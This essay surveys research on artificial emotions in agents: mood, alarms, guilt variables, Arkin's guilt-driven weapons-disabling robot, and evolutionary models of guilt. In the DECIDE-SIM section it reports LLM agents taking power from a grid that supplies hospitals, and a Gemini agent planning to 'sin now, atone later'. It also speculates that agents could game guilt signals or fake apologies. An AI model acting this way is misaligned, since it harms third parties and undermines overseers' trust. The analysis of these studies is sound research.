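The stage-3 pig behaves differently when others are watching. A planner that treated approval as one more value would do the same, so the behaviour doesn't require something like shame, though a defender might say it does. The language-model agents in *PAVE* (2026) come close to being such planners. To decide whether an agent should run a red light, the program gives the model prompts that do not mention emotion. The model estimates, from 1 to 100, how strongly the agent believes others think it ought to stop, and makes a similar estimate of what the agent would gain by driving on. It then judges whether the situation justifies breaking the rule.

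People's reactions to an audience can be out of proportion to anything the audience might do. Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2024), in *Normative Feeling*, retell how the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent his students to ask subway passengers for their seats. Most of the students could not bring themselves to do it, so Milgram tried, and struggled to get the words out. When he finally got a seat, he felt he had to look ill enough to deserve it. Fear of consequences hardly explains this, because the passengers were strangers. A planner that valued strangers' approval for its own sake would also hold back, but without physical reactions such as turning pale.

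An agent therefore needs only a richer utility function to be sensitive to an audience. To check this for a particular agent, an experimenter could use its choices in front of some audiences to estimate how much it values approval, then use that estimate to predict its choices in front of others. If the predictions hold, calling the weight on approval "shame" adds nothing. But if the agent also got worse at an unrelated memory task whenever somebody watched it, being watched would be changing how it thinks as well as what it prefers, as Goldenberg and Gross require of a functional emotion.

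### Moods that outlast their causes

Premise 1 is false for an agent whose emotions last. Two such agents could have the same goals, values and beliefs but choose differently because one of them is still upset by something that happened earlier.

Anagnou and colleagues simulated the evolution of moods of this kind. They gave 100 agents a shared food supply that grew back in waves. Agents that ate well reproduced, and their offspring inherited their traits with occasional mutations. Events such as going hungry, gaining energy or seeing others punished moved an agent's mood up or down, and the mood then affected how much it ate:

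- next mood = (mood + α × effect of recent events) × β
- amount eaten = usual amount + *w* × mood

Here α is how strongly events affect mood, and β is how much of the mood carries over. Evolution set both numbers, and also whether each kind of event raised or lowered the mood and whether a good mood made the agent eat more or less.

When the agents only competed for food, they evolved to eat more when things were going badly, and the population outgrew its food and collapsed. In another version, agents could use a little of their own energy to punish greedy eaters by taking energy from them. These agents evolved to eat less when they were losing energy, since that often meant others were punishing them. Some of these populations avoided the collapse, but they stayed very small because punishment used up so much energy. To confirm that mood was the cause, Anagnou and colleagues artificially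 raised the agents' mood, and on average the agents ate more and punished more.

Goals, values and current beliefs would not be enough to predict what these agents do. However, a planner that kept a running estimate of its risk of punishment would also eat less after being punished, and a utility function could refer to that estimate. The two agents would behave differently when the mood's cause had nothing to do with punishment. Suppose a storm destroys some of the food and both agents know that nobody is punishing them. The moody agent would still eat less because it is losing energy, while the planner would not. This difference would be evidence of a general mood, though here the mood makes the agent worse at looking after itself.

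A lasting mood can also make an agent behave worse towards others. If AgentA, the conscientious driver, already felt guilty about something and had a mood of −0.5, the formulas of Taverner and colleagues would give it 0.61 for complying and 1.31 for speeding. Its guilt about one offence would lead it to commit another, although people usually hope guilt will discourage further offences.

Some evidence suggests that emotional context changes how language models act on values. For the bachelor's thesis *Can Emotional Profiles Help Language Models Predict Value-Aligned Actions*, Önen (2026) wrote 616 scenarios in which values conflict and gave them to three models with one of six emotions or a neutral description. The emotions brought the actions of two models closer to their stated values. But an emotion that improved this match in one model could worsen it in another, so a designer would need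 to test the effect on the model in question before relying on it.

### Interrupting a plan

Max is on his way to buy an ice cream when he hears the old lady shout. His utility function may rank helping her above ice cream, but something else has to make him stop and compare the two. Scheutz lists twelve roles that affect could have in an artificial agent, and the first is an alarm that interrupts whatever the agent is doing.

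Antos and Pfeffer (2011) give a simple version in *Using Emotions to Enhance Decision-Making*. Their agent keeps an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely it is to achieve each goal. If an estimate suddenly falls by more than a set amount, the agent "fears" for that goal and raises its priority. It then chooses the action that does most for its goals, weighted by their value and current priority. If keeping others safe is one of Max's goals, the shout would lower his estimate for it, and he would turn round.

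*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design, in which the agent learns when to change its priorities. A neural network sets the weights on achievement, energy and safety according to the agent's situation, and an already trained controller acts on them. Liu and colleagues rewarded the network only for the agent's long-term survival. It learned to put energy first, and to switch to achievement once the agent could no longer recharge. This worked better than the fixed weights and hand-written rules they compared it with. They call the weights "emotional preferences", but weights that vary with the situation amount to a richer utility function. Their mathematics also shows that the best unrestricted policy would do at least as well as their design.

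Interruption needs more than a utility function, because an agent has to know when to consult it, but it does not obviously need emotion. A smoke alarm interrupts people without having emotions, and the "open-minded" agent that Rao and Georgeff described drops its plan when its beliefs or desires change. Emotion can also interrupt too thoroughly. In Shaheed and Cunningham's system, a strong emotion can stop an agent from deliberating and start a plan that the agent carries out without any appraisal, as happens when the piper takes the children.

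An experiment could send three agents on the same errand and stage emergencies and false alarms along the way. One agent would reconsider everything at each step, one would have an alarm that only made it compare its options again, and one would have a "fear" that also changed what it noticed and remembered. If the agent with fear saved more people than the others with the same amount of computation, emotion would have contributed something beyond interrupting the agent.

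### Deciding cheaply

An agent may not have time to work out the consequences of every plan. Scheutz suggests that it could calculate expected utility when it has time and otherwise rely on emotion to make a choice that is good enough. A richer utility function would not solve the lack of time, since it would take even longer to calculate.

Antos and Pfeffer tested this idea on a problem with five slot machines. Each machine is in a good, medium or bad state, which can change even while nobody is playing it. Finding the best strategy is provably intractable in general. The agent had one goal for each machine, and its hope or fear for a goal rose as that machine's payouts improved or worsened. If its results had barely varied for ten rounds, the agent became "bored" and shuffled its priorities at random, which stopped it from settling too early on a mediocre machine. Antos and Pfeffer report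 that their emotional agents did better than other reasonable shortcuts, both here and in a foraging task. The agents also came close to near-optimal solutions, where these could be computed, with a fraction of the computation.

This is a good argument for shortcuts, but a programmer could rename boredom "random exploration" and get the same results. The case for emotion would be stronger if the same few shortcuts worked almost everywhere, as fear seems to in animals. Antos and Pfeffer designed theirs to transfer between tasks and needed only to adjust the thresholds. But *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* reports that reward functions learned from emotional appraisals tended to suit one kind of task and fail on others.

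Neither of their tasks involved a moral choice, and a shortcut that works well for slot machines may work badly for Max. For example, fear raises the priority of whichever goal is under threat, so if Mary is about to eat the candy, Max's fear of losing it makes him more likely to snatch it. A suitable experiment would tune the shortcuts on one set of moral choices, then test them on unfamiliar ones under increasingly short deadlines, against unemotional shortcuts that take equally long to compute. The emotional agent would have to do better on the unfamiliar choices to show that emotion does more than save time.

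### Signals that other agents can read

People show their emotions, and others adjust to them. *Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021) simulated 400 agents who queue for food and die if they go without it for too long. Agents who saw somebody jump the queue showed negative emotion, which made the offender feel bad. These agents kept to the queue 99% of the time and 54 of them died, compared with 88% and 169 deaths in a society that used plain sanctions. But the emotional agents also considered the possible consequences of their actions, such as dying, and the others did not. In a society programmed to always queue, about 55 died.

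Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, made a fairer comparison. They simulated an epidemic in which infected agents are supposed to stay at home, and gave each society about the same amount of feedback. In one society, all of the feedback was forced quarantine. In the others, nearly half of it was milder, such as a display of emotion, an explicit warning, or a hint. A hint shows approval or disapproval, and the offender also infers from it that punishment may follow.

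| Feedback | Healthy at the end | Died | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine only | 78% | 20% | 37% |
| Quarantine and emotion | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Quarantine and warnings | 76% | 21% | 35% |
| Quarantine and hints | 98% | 2% | 94% |

Replacing some of the quarantine with displays of emotion gave worse results than quarantine alone. Hints did far better than anything else, perhaps because they combined an immediate reaction with information about the future. The comparison did not include a society that combines a warning with a small immediate fine. Such a society would be hard to tell apart from the one with hints, because an emotion in the program is only a number added to or subtracted from the agent's reward.

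Emotional signals might matter more when agents need to make believable threats and promises. The economist Robert Frank argued that anger commits people to punishing cheats even when they lose more than they gain by it, and that guilt commits them to honesty even when they would benefit from cheating. This explains why, in the Pied Piper runs, the piper expects the villagers to pay even when he thinks they care only about themselves. If they refused, his anger would make him take their children. A stage-2 piper would not get angry, so he cannot make the threat and there is no deal. Even a piper who had made the threat might decide, once the villagers refused to pay, that he would gain nothing by taking the children.

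A desire for revenge in the piper's utility function would work as well as anger, provided the villagers could see the desire and he could not delete it when it became inconvenient. An artificial agent has trouble meeting both conditions, since it can display anger without giving anything up, whatever its internal state. Tzeng and colleagues assumed in both studies that all signals were honest. Anagnou and colleagues expect agents who could influence one another's moods to face free riders who stop responding, and manipulators who make others feel bad to get more food.

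In an experiment, some pipers could bluff, and each group of villagers could see either a display of anger, a plain threat, or the piper's utility function. If villagers who saw the utility function paid at least as reliably as those who saw the anger, the threat would not need emotion. Human villagers might respond differently, because most people can read an angry face more easily than a utility function. That would be a reason to give the piper an angry face, even if he could make all his decisions without anger.

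## Guilt as a brake on later actions

If Max steals the candy despite the self-reproach he anticipated, the guilt he feels afterwards could still make him apologise to Mary or leave her next candy alone. Several designers have given artificial agents this kind of guilt, as a variable that rises when the agent does wrong and then changes its later actions.

### Guilt, shame, regret and remorse

Emotion Researcher's *The Functions of Guilt*, like most work on artificial guilt, distinguishes guilt about a particular act from shame about the whole person. Max feels guilty if he thinks taking the candy was wrong, and ashamed if he thinks it makes him a thief. Guilty people tend to make amends, while ashamed people tend to hide. The psychologist Chris Moore, in Dalhousie University's *Book Talk* (2026), argues that the purpose of guilt is to make people repair their relationships. The self-reproach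 in Max's model concerns a blameworthy act, so it is closer to guilt than to shame.

Regret doesn't require wrongdoing. Max might regret the theft only because the candy was stale. He might also feel guilty about a theft that went perfectly, like the man in the essay *Guilt* who kills his brother to inherit the throne and becomes king as planned. In the OCC model, remorse requires both guilt and distress at the outcome, so Max feels it only if he also loses something he wanted because of the theft, such as dinner with Mary. Many people use "remorse" more loosely, for any strong guilt.

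### A robot that disables its own weapons

In 2009 Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam designed an "ethical adaptor" for armed military robots. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it together with an "ethical governor", which blocks attacks that would break the laws of war. The adaptor deals with attacks that the governor allowed but that turned out worse than expected. It works in four steps:

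1. Before firing, the robot estimates the harm to civilians, friendly troops and civilian buildings.
2. Afterwards it compares this estimate with the actual harm, using its sensors and reports from people on the ground. If the harm exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the robot calculates an amount of guilt.
3. It adds this to a running total, which cannot fall during the mission. Criticism from operators also raises the total.
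4. Each class of weapon has a guilt threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive class. When the total passes a threshold, the robot loses that class of weapon. At the maximum it loses all of them and can only do work such as surveillance.

The guilt from one attack is

guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* is the weighted sum of the harms plus a term set by the operator, *θ* is the robot's threshold for guilt, and *a* depends on the mission's importance. Arkin and colleagues based the formula on a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck, who used it to calculate the log odds that a person feels guilty in a given situation. The adaptor uses the formula to calculate how much guilt the robot should have.

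In a simulated test, a robot helicopter patrolled two zones with guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. It bombed a target in the first zone, expecting no harm to civilians, but killed two and badly damaged a building. Each civilian death had a weight of 1, underestimating civilian deaths had a weight of 50, and underestimating damage to buildings had a weight of 25. The mission was of medium importance, so *a* was 0.75:

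guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

After losing its bombs, the robot attacked the next target with missiles and again killed more civilians than it had predicted. Its guilt reached the maximum of 100, and it lost its remaining weapons. Arkin and colleagues chose all these numbers arbitrarily, so the test shows that the program follows its rules but not that the rules are good.

Nearly all of the 57.75 comes from the robot's wrong predictions. If it had correctly predicted both the deaths and the damage to the building, and the target had been important enough to allow them, the formula would have given at most 1.5. People usually feel guiltier about harm they foresaw. Arkin and colleagues designed the adaptor only for unintended harm and left foreseen harm to the governor, so the robot's guilt measures bad forecasting more than wrongdoing.

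The robot's guilt also rises less on important missions. With *a* at 0.5, the same attack would add only 38.5, so guilt restrains the robot least when there is most reason to fire. An operator who accepts responsibility can override this restraint altogether.

Arkin and colleagues state that "guilt" here is only the name of a variable, and that a count of serious misjudgements could restrict the weapons in the same way. They also planned, but had not implemented, a review after each mission that could turn the causes of guilt into new prohibitions. This would have brought the adaptor closer to human guilt, which can change what a person considers acceptable. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to add compassion and remorse to robots that care for children or elderly people. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes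 a later project that uses moral emotions to help a robot choose when different ethical theories recommend different actions.

### Telling language models that they feel guilty

A program can tell a language model in words that the model feels guilty, even though the model has no list of weapons for a guilt variable to switch off. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, tested this in a simulation called DECIDE-SIM. Four copies of the same model try to survive for 13 turns, and each loses one unit of power per turn. They can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, or take 10 from a power grid. Their instructions say that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that tapping it harms people and is "a major ethical violation". They can also talk, invite one another to meetings, and give each other power if they meet at a discussion table.

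When power is scarce, each of the four agents starts with 10 units and needs 12.5 to survive. The battery holds another 10, so all four survive if each draws 2.5. In the other two versions, each agent starts with 15 or 30 units and can survive without drawing any.

Mohammadi and Yavari first ran eleven models, all now old, without any guilt. When power was scarce, Claude 3.5 Haiku tapped the grid 0.1 times per run on average, and 45% of its agents survived. Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped it 36 times, and all its agents survived. It still tapped the grid about 25 times when power was plentiful, so the need to survive doesn't explain its behaviour. Hardly any of the models' agents gave each other power.

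The researchers then added their Ethical Self-Regulation System, which keeps two numbers for each agent, both capped at 10. They call them "cortisol" and "endorphin", but the numbers stand for guilt and satisfaction. After each turn, the program updates them as follows:

- guilt = max(0, previous guilt − 1), plus 10 if the agent tapped the grid
- satisfaction = max(0, previous satisfaction − 1), plus 8 if the agent gave or received power, plus 5 if it is at the discussion table

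When either number passes a threshold, the program adds a message to the model's prompt for its next move. The guilt message says that the agent feels strong guilt and has "an impulse to rectify my mistake". Mohammadi and Yavari chose the rate of decay so that the effect of one tap would last about three turns, which suggests a threshold of around 7. Making amends does not reduce the guilt number, but waiting lets it decay until the message stops.

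They tested the system on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B, two of the models that tapped the grid most, with ten runs in each condition. They also tried removing guilt or satisfaction, and adding a memory in which the program recorded each tap and the guilt that followed. As a control, they left out the two numbers and stated in the agents' initial instructions that tapping the grid would make them feel guilty and that sharing power would make them feel satisfied. The averages per run when power was scarce were:

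| Condition | Gemini: taps | Qwen: taps | Gemini: gifts of power | Qwen: gifts of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emotions | 36.0 | 31.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Satisfaction only | 33.1 | 20.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Guilt only | 8.8 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Guilt and satisfaction | 8.2 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Guilt, satisfaction and memory | 5.7 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Initial instructions only | 8.5 | 20.8 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

The full system greatly reduced tapping, and most of the reduction came from guilt. The largest effect was in Gemini's agents, which went from tapping the grid on 69% of their turns to 15%. That is a drop of 54 percentage points, which Mohammadi and Yavari describe as a 54% reduction, but the relative fall is more than three-quarters.

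Their other main result, that cooperation rose by over 1000%, is much less impressive than it sounds. Gemini's score for prosocial behaviour rose from 0.2 to 10.94, but the 10.94 is the sum of 10.90 messages and invitations per run and 0.04 gifts of power per agent per turn. Agents that sent as many messages and invitations but gave away no power would have scored almost as well. The Gemini agents did begin to share power, but only about twice per run.

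The control casts doubt on whether the guilt variable itself caused the improvement. With Gemini, the initial instructions worked about as well as the system without memory. With Qwen, they worked much worse when power was scarce, but equally well in the middle condition. When power was plentiful, both models tapped the grid less often with the instructions (2.7 times against 4.8 for Gemini, and 1.8 against 3.6 for Qwen), though Qwen's results varied widely between runs. The instructions also produced more gifts of power than the system without memory in all six comparisons.

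Adding memory reduced tapping further in every case, and the system with memory did better than the instructions in five of the six comparisons. But the memory also reminded the agent of what it had done. Mohammadi and Yavari did not test showing a plain reminder at the same moments as the guilt message, such as "You tapped the grid on turn 4 and cut power to a hospital". Without that comparison, the results support giving a model timely feedback about its wrongdoing, but they don't show that the feedback has to mention guilt.

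### Which guilty agents survive

Guilt reduces what an agent earns, so agents without guilt may do better and replace those that feel it. Researchers have studied this risk with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players meet for several rounds, and agents then tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

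*Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) builds on Arkin and Ulam's variable by giving each agent a count of its wrongs and a threshold. An agent that reaches its threshold loses some of its payoff, either by punishing itself or by apologising. In the simplest version, some agents feel guilty after a single defection and others never do. Some of the guilty agents then start cooperating, while others take the loss and keep defecting.

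When agents felt guilty about every defection, guilt died out. An agent that reformed after one defection kept cooperating with partners who felt no guilt, and they exploited it in every later round. Guilt could spread when agents felt it only toward partners who had cooperated, or who had defected but also shown guilt. Pereira and colleagues compare this to war, where people feel less guilty about harming someone who is trying to harm them.

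Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, call this conditional kind "social guilt", and add a cost for finding out what the partner feels. Let *c* be the cost of cooperating, *b* the benefit to the partner, *γ* the cost of guilt, *s* the cost of reading the partner and *n* the number of rounds. One strategy beats another, in their sense, if it earns more in a large population split evenly between the two. Agents with social guilt who reform then beat

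- guilty agents who keep defecting, if *γ* > *c* + *s*/(*n* − 1)
- agents who always defect and feel no guilt, if *γ* < (*n* − 1)(*b* − *c*) − (*n* + 1)*s*

If *b* is 2, *c* is 1, *s* is 0.1 and there are ten rounds, the payoff lost to guilt has to be between about 1.01 and 7.9. If the loss is smaller, agents accept it and keep defecting. If it is larger, agents that feel no guilt do better.

Guilt can still fail to take over when both conditions are met. When everyone could meet everyone else, social guilt did best when it cost about as much as cooperating. Above that level, guilty agents lost out to agents who always cooperated, because the guilty agents defected first and then bore the cost of guilt. Defectors could then exploit the agents who always cooperated. Guilt spread more easily when agents dealt only with their neighbours. On a grid of 900 agents with *b* at 2 and little or no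 cost for reading partners, social guilt dominated over most of the range from 1 to 8. Even guilt that ignored the partner's feelings could survive on networks, because guilty agents formed clusters that defectors could not easily exploit.

In these models, the guilty agents defect deliberately at the start. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) instead studies agents who usually cooperate but defect by accident 1% of the time. Some players respond to any defection by defecting for the rest of the game, so one mistake can ruin a long partnership. Guilt-prone players also respond this way unless the defector apologises, and they give up some of their payoff to apologise for their own mistakes. Fakers always defect and then apologise, and their partners believe them with probability *p*.

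Guilty apology is most likely to evolve when partners interact for a long time, when guilt is hard to fake, and when apologising reduces a player's payoff by a small or moderate amount. This loss can keep fakers out because a sincere player apologises once and then cooperates with its partner for many rounds, while a faker exploits its partner for one round before having to apologise again. With games lasting 20 rounds on average, a loss of 0.4 worked best among those tested when partners believed fakers 95% of the time, and 0.2 worked best when they believed them 90% of the time. When fakers were less convincing, a loss only made guilt less likely to evolve.

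A language model can write a convincing apology whatever it plans to do next, so its partners would have to rely on the agent incurring a real loss, and somebody would have to check that it did. Arkin and Ulam's robot does incur such a loss, because its guilt can disable its weapons.

The evolutionary models describe behaviour, and Rosenstock and O'Connor point out that an organism can cooperate without feeling guilt. The behaviour may not even be specific to guilt. Kurth objects that another evolutionary theory, by Ramsey and Deem, does not distinguish guilt from shame clearly enough to establish which one it explains. An agent that accepts a loss after doing wrong and then cooperates could equally be ashamed.

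### How guilt can fail

An agent cannot feel guilty about an act until it has done it. The two civilians die before the robot loses its bombs, and a reformed defector in the evolutionary models still cheats every new partner once. In DECIDE-SIM, the four Qwen agents with guilt and memory tapped the grid 3.9 times per run when power was scarce, or about once each. One tap gave an agent 20 units in total, more than it needed to survive, so it lost little by stopping there. Guilt prevented most hoarding, but not the first theft from a hospital. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had no guilt variable, almost never tapped the grid.

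Anticipated guilt could prevent the first offence, which Pereira and colleagues describe as an important function of human guilt. The agents in the control condition knew from the start that tapping the grid would make them feel guilty, but some that ran short of power were willing to feel guilty in exchange for more. One Gemini agent decided to tap the grid and then "try and alleviate my guilt by transferring power to another agent". Mohammadi and Yavari call this strategy "sin now, atone later". They report that it never arose under their own system, where guilt came only after the act. That timing avoids the bargaining but gives up the chance to deter the first offence.

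Guilt can also be triggered by the wrong things or lead to the wrong repair. The guilty agents in DECIDE-SIM apologised to one another and offered one another power, although the people they had harmed were in the hospitals and homes. One agent, Gamma, tried to make up for tapping the grid by giving power to other agents. The simulation had no action for returning power to the grid, so the agents could not repair the harm. The guilt variable also depends on a designer's list of offences. In DECIDE-SIM the list has one entry, so an agent could empty the shared battery and leave the others to shut down without raising its guilt variable.

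An agent that learns from experience might find ways to avoid the guilt signal while still doing wrong. The robot's guilt depends on the gap between predicted and actual harm. If Arkin and Ulam had trained it to keep its guilt low, it could have learned to predict more harm, up to the limit the governor allows, or to avoid looking closely at the damage. An agent in DECIDE-SIM could earn satisfaction by sitting at the discussion table without helping anyone, since two turns there bring its satisfaction to 9. Neither system learned in this way, so these risks have not been observed. Planned atonement is the closest evidence that agents would exploit such a signal. Battaglino and Damiano's proposed rule for coping with shame has a similar fault, because it lets Charlie feel better about stealing by caring less about honesty.

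A designer could close some of these gaps by letting guilt fall only when the harm has been repaired, and by having someone other than the agent confirm the repair. Max's guilt would then last until Mary confirmed that she had her candy back. This would work for a stolen candy, but the robot cannot bring back the two civilians, so its guilt would have to stay at the same level.

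## Using emotions to justify a choice

Mary may want an explanation from Max as well as an apology. If he asked for the candy because he would have been ashamed to steal it, he can tell her so. Whether this justifies his choice depends on what Mary wants to know, because people use "justification" for several things:

- the reasons that make a choice right, such as the fact that the candy belongs to Mary
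- the causes that produced the choice, such as a calculation in which stealing scored −0.27
- the account that the agent gives to other people

The justification someone gives for a choice can differ from what caused it, even when the choice is right. A judge might take a bribe to acquit an innocent woman, then cite the weak evidence against her. The verdict is right, but the judge's explanation leaves out the bribe that caused it.

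Shame does not make Max's choice not to steal the candy right, because stealing it would be wrong even if he were shameless. At most, shame indicates what makes stealing wrong, and only if it is fitting, meaning that there is something to be ashamed of. A boy who pretends in front of his classmates not to know his father, a cleaner, could also truthfully say that he would have been ashamed to acknowledge him, but this only explains his behavior and does not justify it. Shame is also unpleasant, so Max has a selfish reason to avoid it, but a pill that numbed his shame would spare him the feeling just as well, even if he stole the candy.

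Shame works better as a cause of Max's choice than as a justification for it. If Max predicted no self-reproach, stealing would score 0.72 and asking only 0.32, so he would steal. By mentioning shame, Max also tells Mary that he cares about honesty himself and does not merely know the rule, but he could say the same words whatever had happened in his program.

### Choosing between justifications

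*Emotions in Rational Decision Making*, by Nawwab, Bench-Capon and Dunne, describes an agent that chooses between actions by comparing their justifications. Each justification links an action to the new situation it would bring about in the present circumstances, the goal that situation achieves, and the value that goal promotes. One action can have several justifications. For example, a government might justify higher taxes by the goal of redistributing income, which promotes equality, or by the goal of spending more on defence, which promotes national security.

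Two justifications attack each other if the agent cannot act on both. An attack defeats its target unless the agent ranks the value behind the target above the value behind the attacker. The agent then looks for the largest set of justifications that do not defeat one another and can answer every attack from outside the set.

In one example, Karen and Teddy are travelling from Liverpool to a conference in Paris. The plane is faster, the train is more comfortable, and both would enjoy company. Karen ranks comfort first, company second and speed last, so her justification for taking the train survives every attack. Teddy ranks company first, then speed, then comfort. He can defend either flying with Karen or taking the train with her, so his best choice depends on hers.

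Emotions enter because each traveller's result depends on the other. The formulas are:

- gratitude = importance of the outcome × unexpectedness of the other's action
- displeasure = (importance of the desired outcome − importance of the actual outcome) × unexpectedness of the other's action

The agent numbers its values from least to most important, and an outcome's importance is the sum of the numbers of the values it promotes. For Karen, travelling by train with Teddy promotes comfort (3) and company (2), so its importance is 5. If she thought he was equally likely to fly, his choice of the train has an unexpectedness of 0.5, and her gratitude is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. Over time, gratitude builds up into liking and displeasure into dislike, and these change how much the other person's interests matter to the agent. Karen may therefore give more weight to Teddy's wish for speed and agree to fly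 next time. Nawwab and colleagues see this as a way for agents to learn to take turns.

### Whether a past favour should count

Their longer example concerns the head of an academic department, who cares most about its reputation and publications. The head cares less about each staff member's professional experience (weight 7) and happiness (weight 6). The head offers a training course to three people, here called Ana, Ben and Carl. Ana and Ben attend, but Carl doesn't because he dislikes training. Later the department has two places at a conference that all three would enjoy.

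| | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the course | Yes | Yes | No |
| Head's liking afterwards | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.8 |
| Weight of happiness before | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Weight of happiness after | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Goes to the conference | Yes | Yes | No |

Carl's absence distresses the head, who then cares less about keeping staff happy, so everyone's happiness counts for less. Gratitude restores 0.3 for Ana and Ben, which decides who goes, since all three would otherwise have tied. The 1.8 for displeasure is twice what the formula gives, but correcting it leaves the 0.3 gap unchanged.

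This is arguably fair, since the head asked all three for the same thing and Carl could have earned a place by attending. Nawwab and colleagues point out that such a head encourages cooperation, because Carl lost something he wanted more by skipping the course. But Karen rewards Teddy by giving up her own comfort, whereas the head rewards Ana and Ben with places that belong to the department, and to which Carl also has a claim.

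The formulas also measure favours badly. They leave out Carl's reason for staying away, so he would cause as much displeasure if he had been looking after a sick child. The most reliable people also get the least credit. Ana gets 0.3 because the head was 90% sure she would attend, while someone whom the head gave only a 10% chance of attending would get 2.7 for doing the same thing.

Nawwab and colleagues distinguish liking from bias. A manager who likes Teddy may put his speed ahead of Karen's, but should not put his comfort ahead of her speed if speed matters more than comfort. They suggest forbidding agents to show such bias, but their formulas do not prevent it. Ana later impresses leading academics at the conference, which raises the head's liking for her to 9.75. That alone would raise her happiness from 6 to 15.75, far above each colleague's initial 7 for experience. They had not yet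 added emotions to their working program, so they had not tested how often this would happen.

One way to tell fairness from favouritism is to ask how the head could justify the decision to Carl. Carl could accept a rule that people who attend training get priority for conferences, especially if he knew it beforehand, and the head could apply it without feeling grateful to anybody. But the head's warmth towards Ana and Ben gives Carl no reason to accept the result. If the decision is fair, it is fair because of the rule, and gratitude only happened to produce the same decision.

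The agent's own justification would include neither. It would be that sending Ana to the conference will make her happy, though sending Carl would make him happy too. Justifications of this form identify the value that a choice promotes, but not why one person's happiness came to outrank another's.

### Keeping a verdict after losing the reasons

The reasons people give for a moral verdict can also differ from what produced it. The best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, which Haidt cited for his social intuitionist model. In 2000, he and two colleagues interviewed 31 students about several situations, including a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex while on holiday. They use two forms of birth control, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer challenged each reason the students gave for condemning them. If a student mentioned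 inbreeding, for instance, the interviewer could point to the birth control. Approval rose from 20% to 32% during the interview, so most students kept their verdict, and many said they could not explain it but just knew the act was wrong.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that such students do have reasons, because they don't believe the story. When they asked 24 students how believable it was that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, the average answer was 25 out of 100. They then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt had. Of these, 21 disapproved, and none changed their mind when the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. During the interview, 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, but all 21 still expected bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed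 out the contradiction, most of those asked said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

Some of the students' reasons did not depend on actual harm. A student could condemn Julie and Mark for taking a risk, just as drunk driving is wrong even when the driver gets home safely. Many students who had given this kind of reason still dropped it after the interviewer's speech.

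In a further study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people without such reasons and found 14, who believed that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable if nobody is harmed. Four of them had disapproved of the siblings. After interviews about this inconsistency, only one still disapproved and could not resolve it, so by this count moral dumbfounding is very rare.

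In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues reply that agreeing with a reason does not show that it produced the verdict. They imagine a man who turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will have made the beach crowded, he says, "Yeah exactly!", although the crowd played no part in his decision.

They therefore credited people with a reason only if those people had also stated it in their own words. For harm to count as a reason, the person also had to apply it consistently, for example by objecting to boxing and contact sports. In their largest study, 502 people read about Julie and Mark. After the researchers excluded those who had a reason by this standard, 345 remained, of whom 69 said that the act was wrong but that they could not think of a reason. The study also showed a weakness in the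 earlier method, because 66 of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour had endorsed a principle that Royzman and colleagues would have treated as their reason for condemning it.

The stricter standard probably misses some genuine reasons. A person can worry about damage to a family and still accept bruises in rugby, and people may act on reasons they cannot put into words. The true rate of dumbfounding is therefore hard to estimate, but most participants who condemned the siblings offered a reason, and a minority admitted they had none.

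Even real dumbfounding would not show that emotion produced the verdict. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, gave people in several countries four stories each. About half of the Chinese and Indian participants said at least once that something was wrong but they had no reason. In the Indian sample, this happened most often with the footbridge dilemma (26%), compared with 24% for eating meat from a corpse and 18% for incest. Disgust is an unlikely explanation for the footbridge case. The researchers suggest that people learn to classify some acts as wrong through repetition and seldom discuss why, particularly when the act is taboo. Such a habit could produce a verdict without reasons or much feeling.

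*Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,686 people in which mental load made participants less likely to give reasons and more likely to be dumbfounded, but did not change their verdicts. This fits the idea that explaining a judgement is a separate task from making it, and that people can fail at one without failing at the other.

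A designer could build the same separation into an agent by having one component choose and another write a plausible explanation. Max need not work this way, because a program can produce his explanation from the same numbers that determined his choice.

### Whether people want emotional explanations

People mention emotions when they explain what a robot has done. For the thesis *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, Kaptein (2020) showed some participants films of a humanoid robot coping with a distressing situation, and others films of a human actor behaving the same way. Participants then explained the behaviour in their own words. They cited emotions only slightly less often for the robot than for the actor. Kaptein concludes that a robot will often need to cite emotions to explain itself as a person would.

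This does not show that people find such explanations better when a robot gives them. Kaptein left the explanations' effect on trust to later work. Preferences also varied with age in another of the thesis's experiments, where adults were more likely than children to prefer explanations that cited the robot's goals over ones that cited its beliefs.

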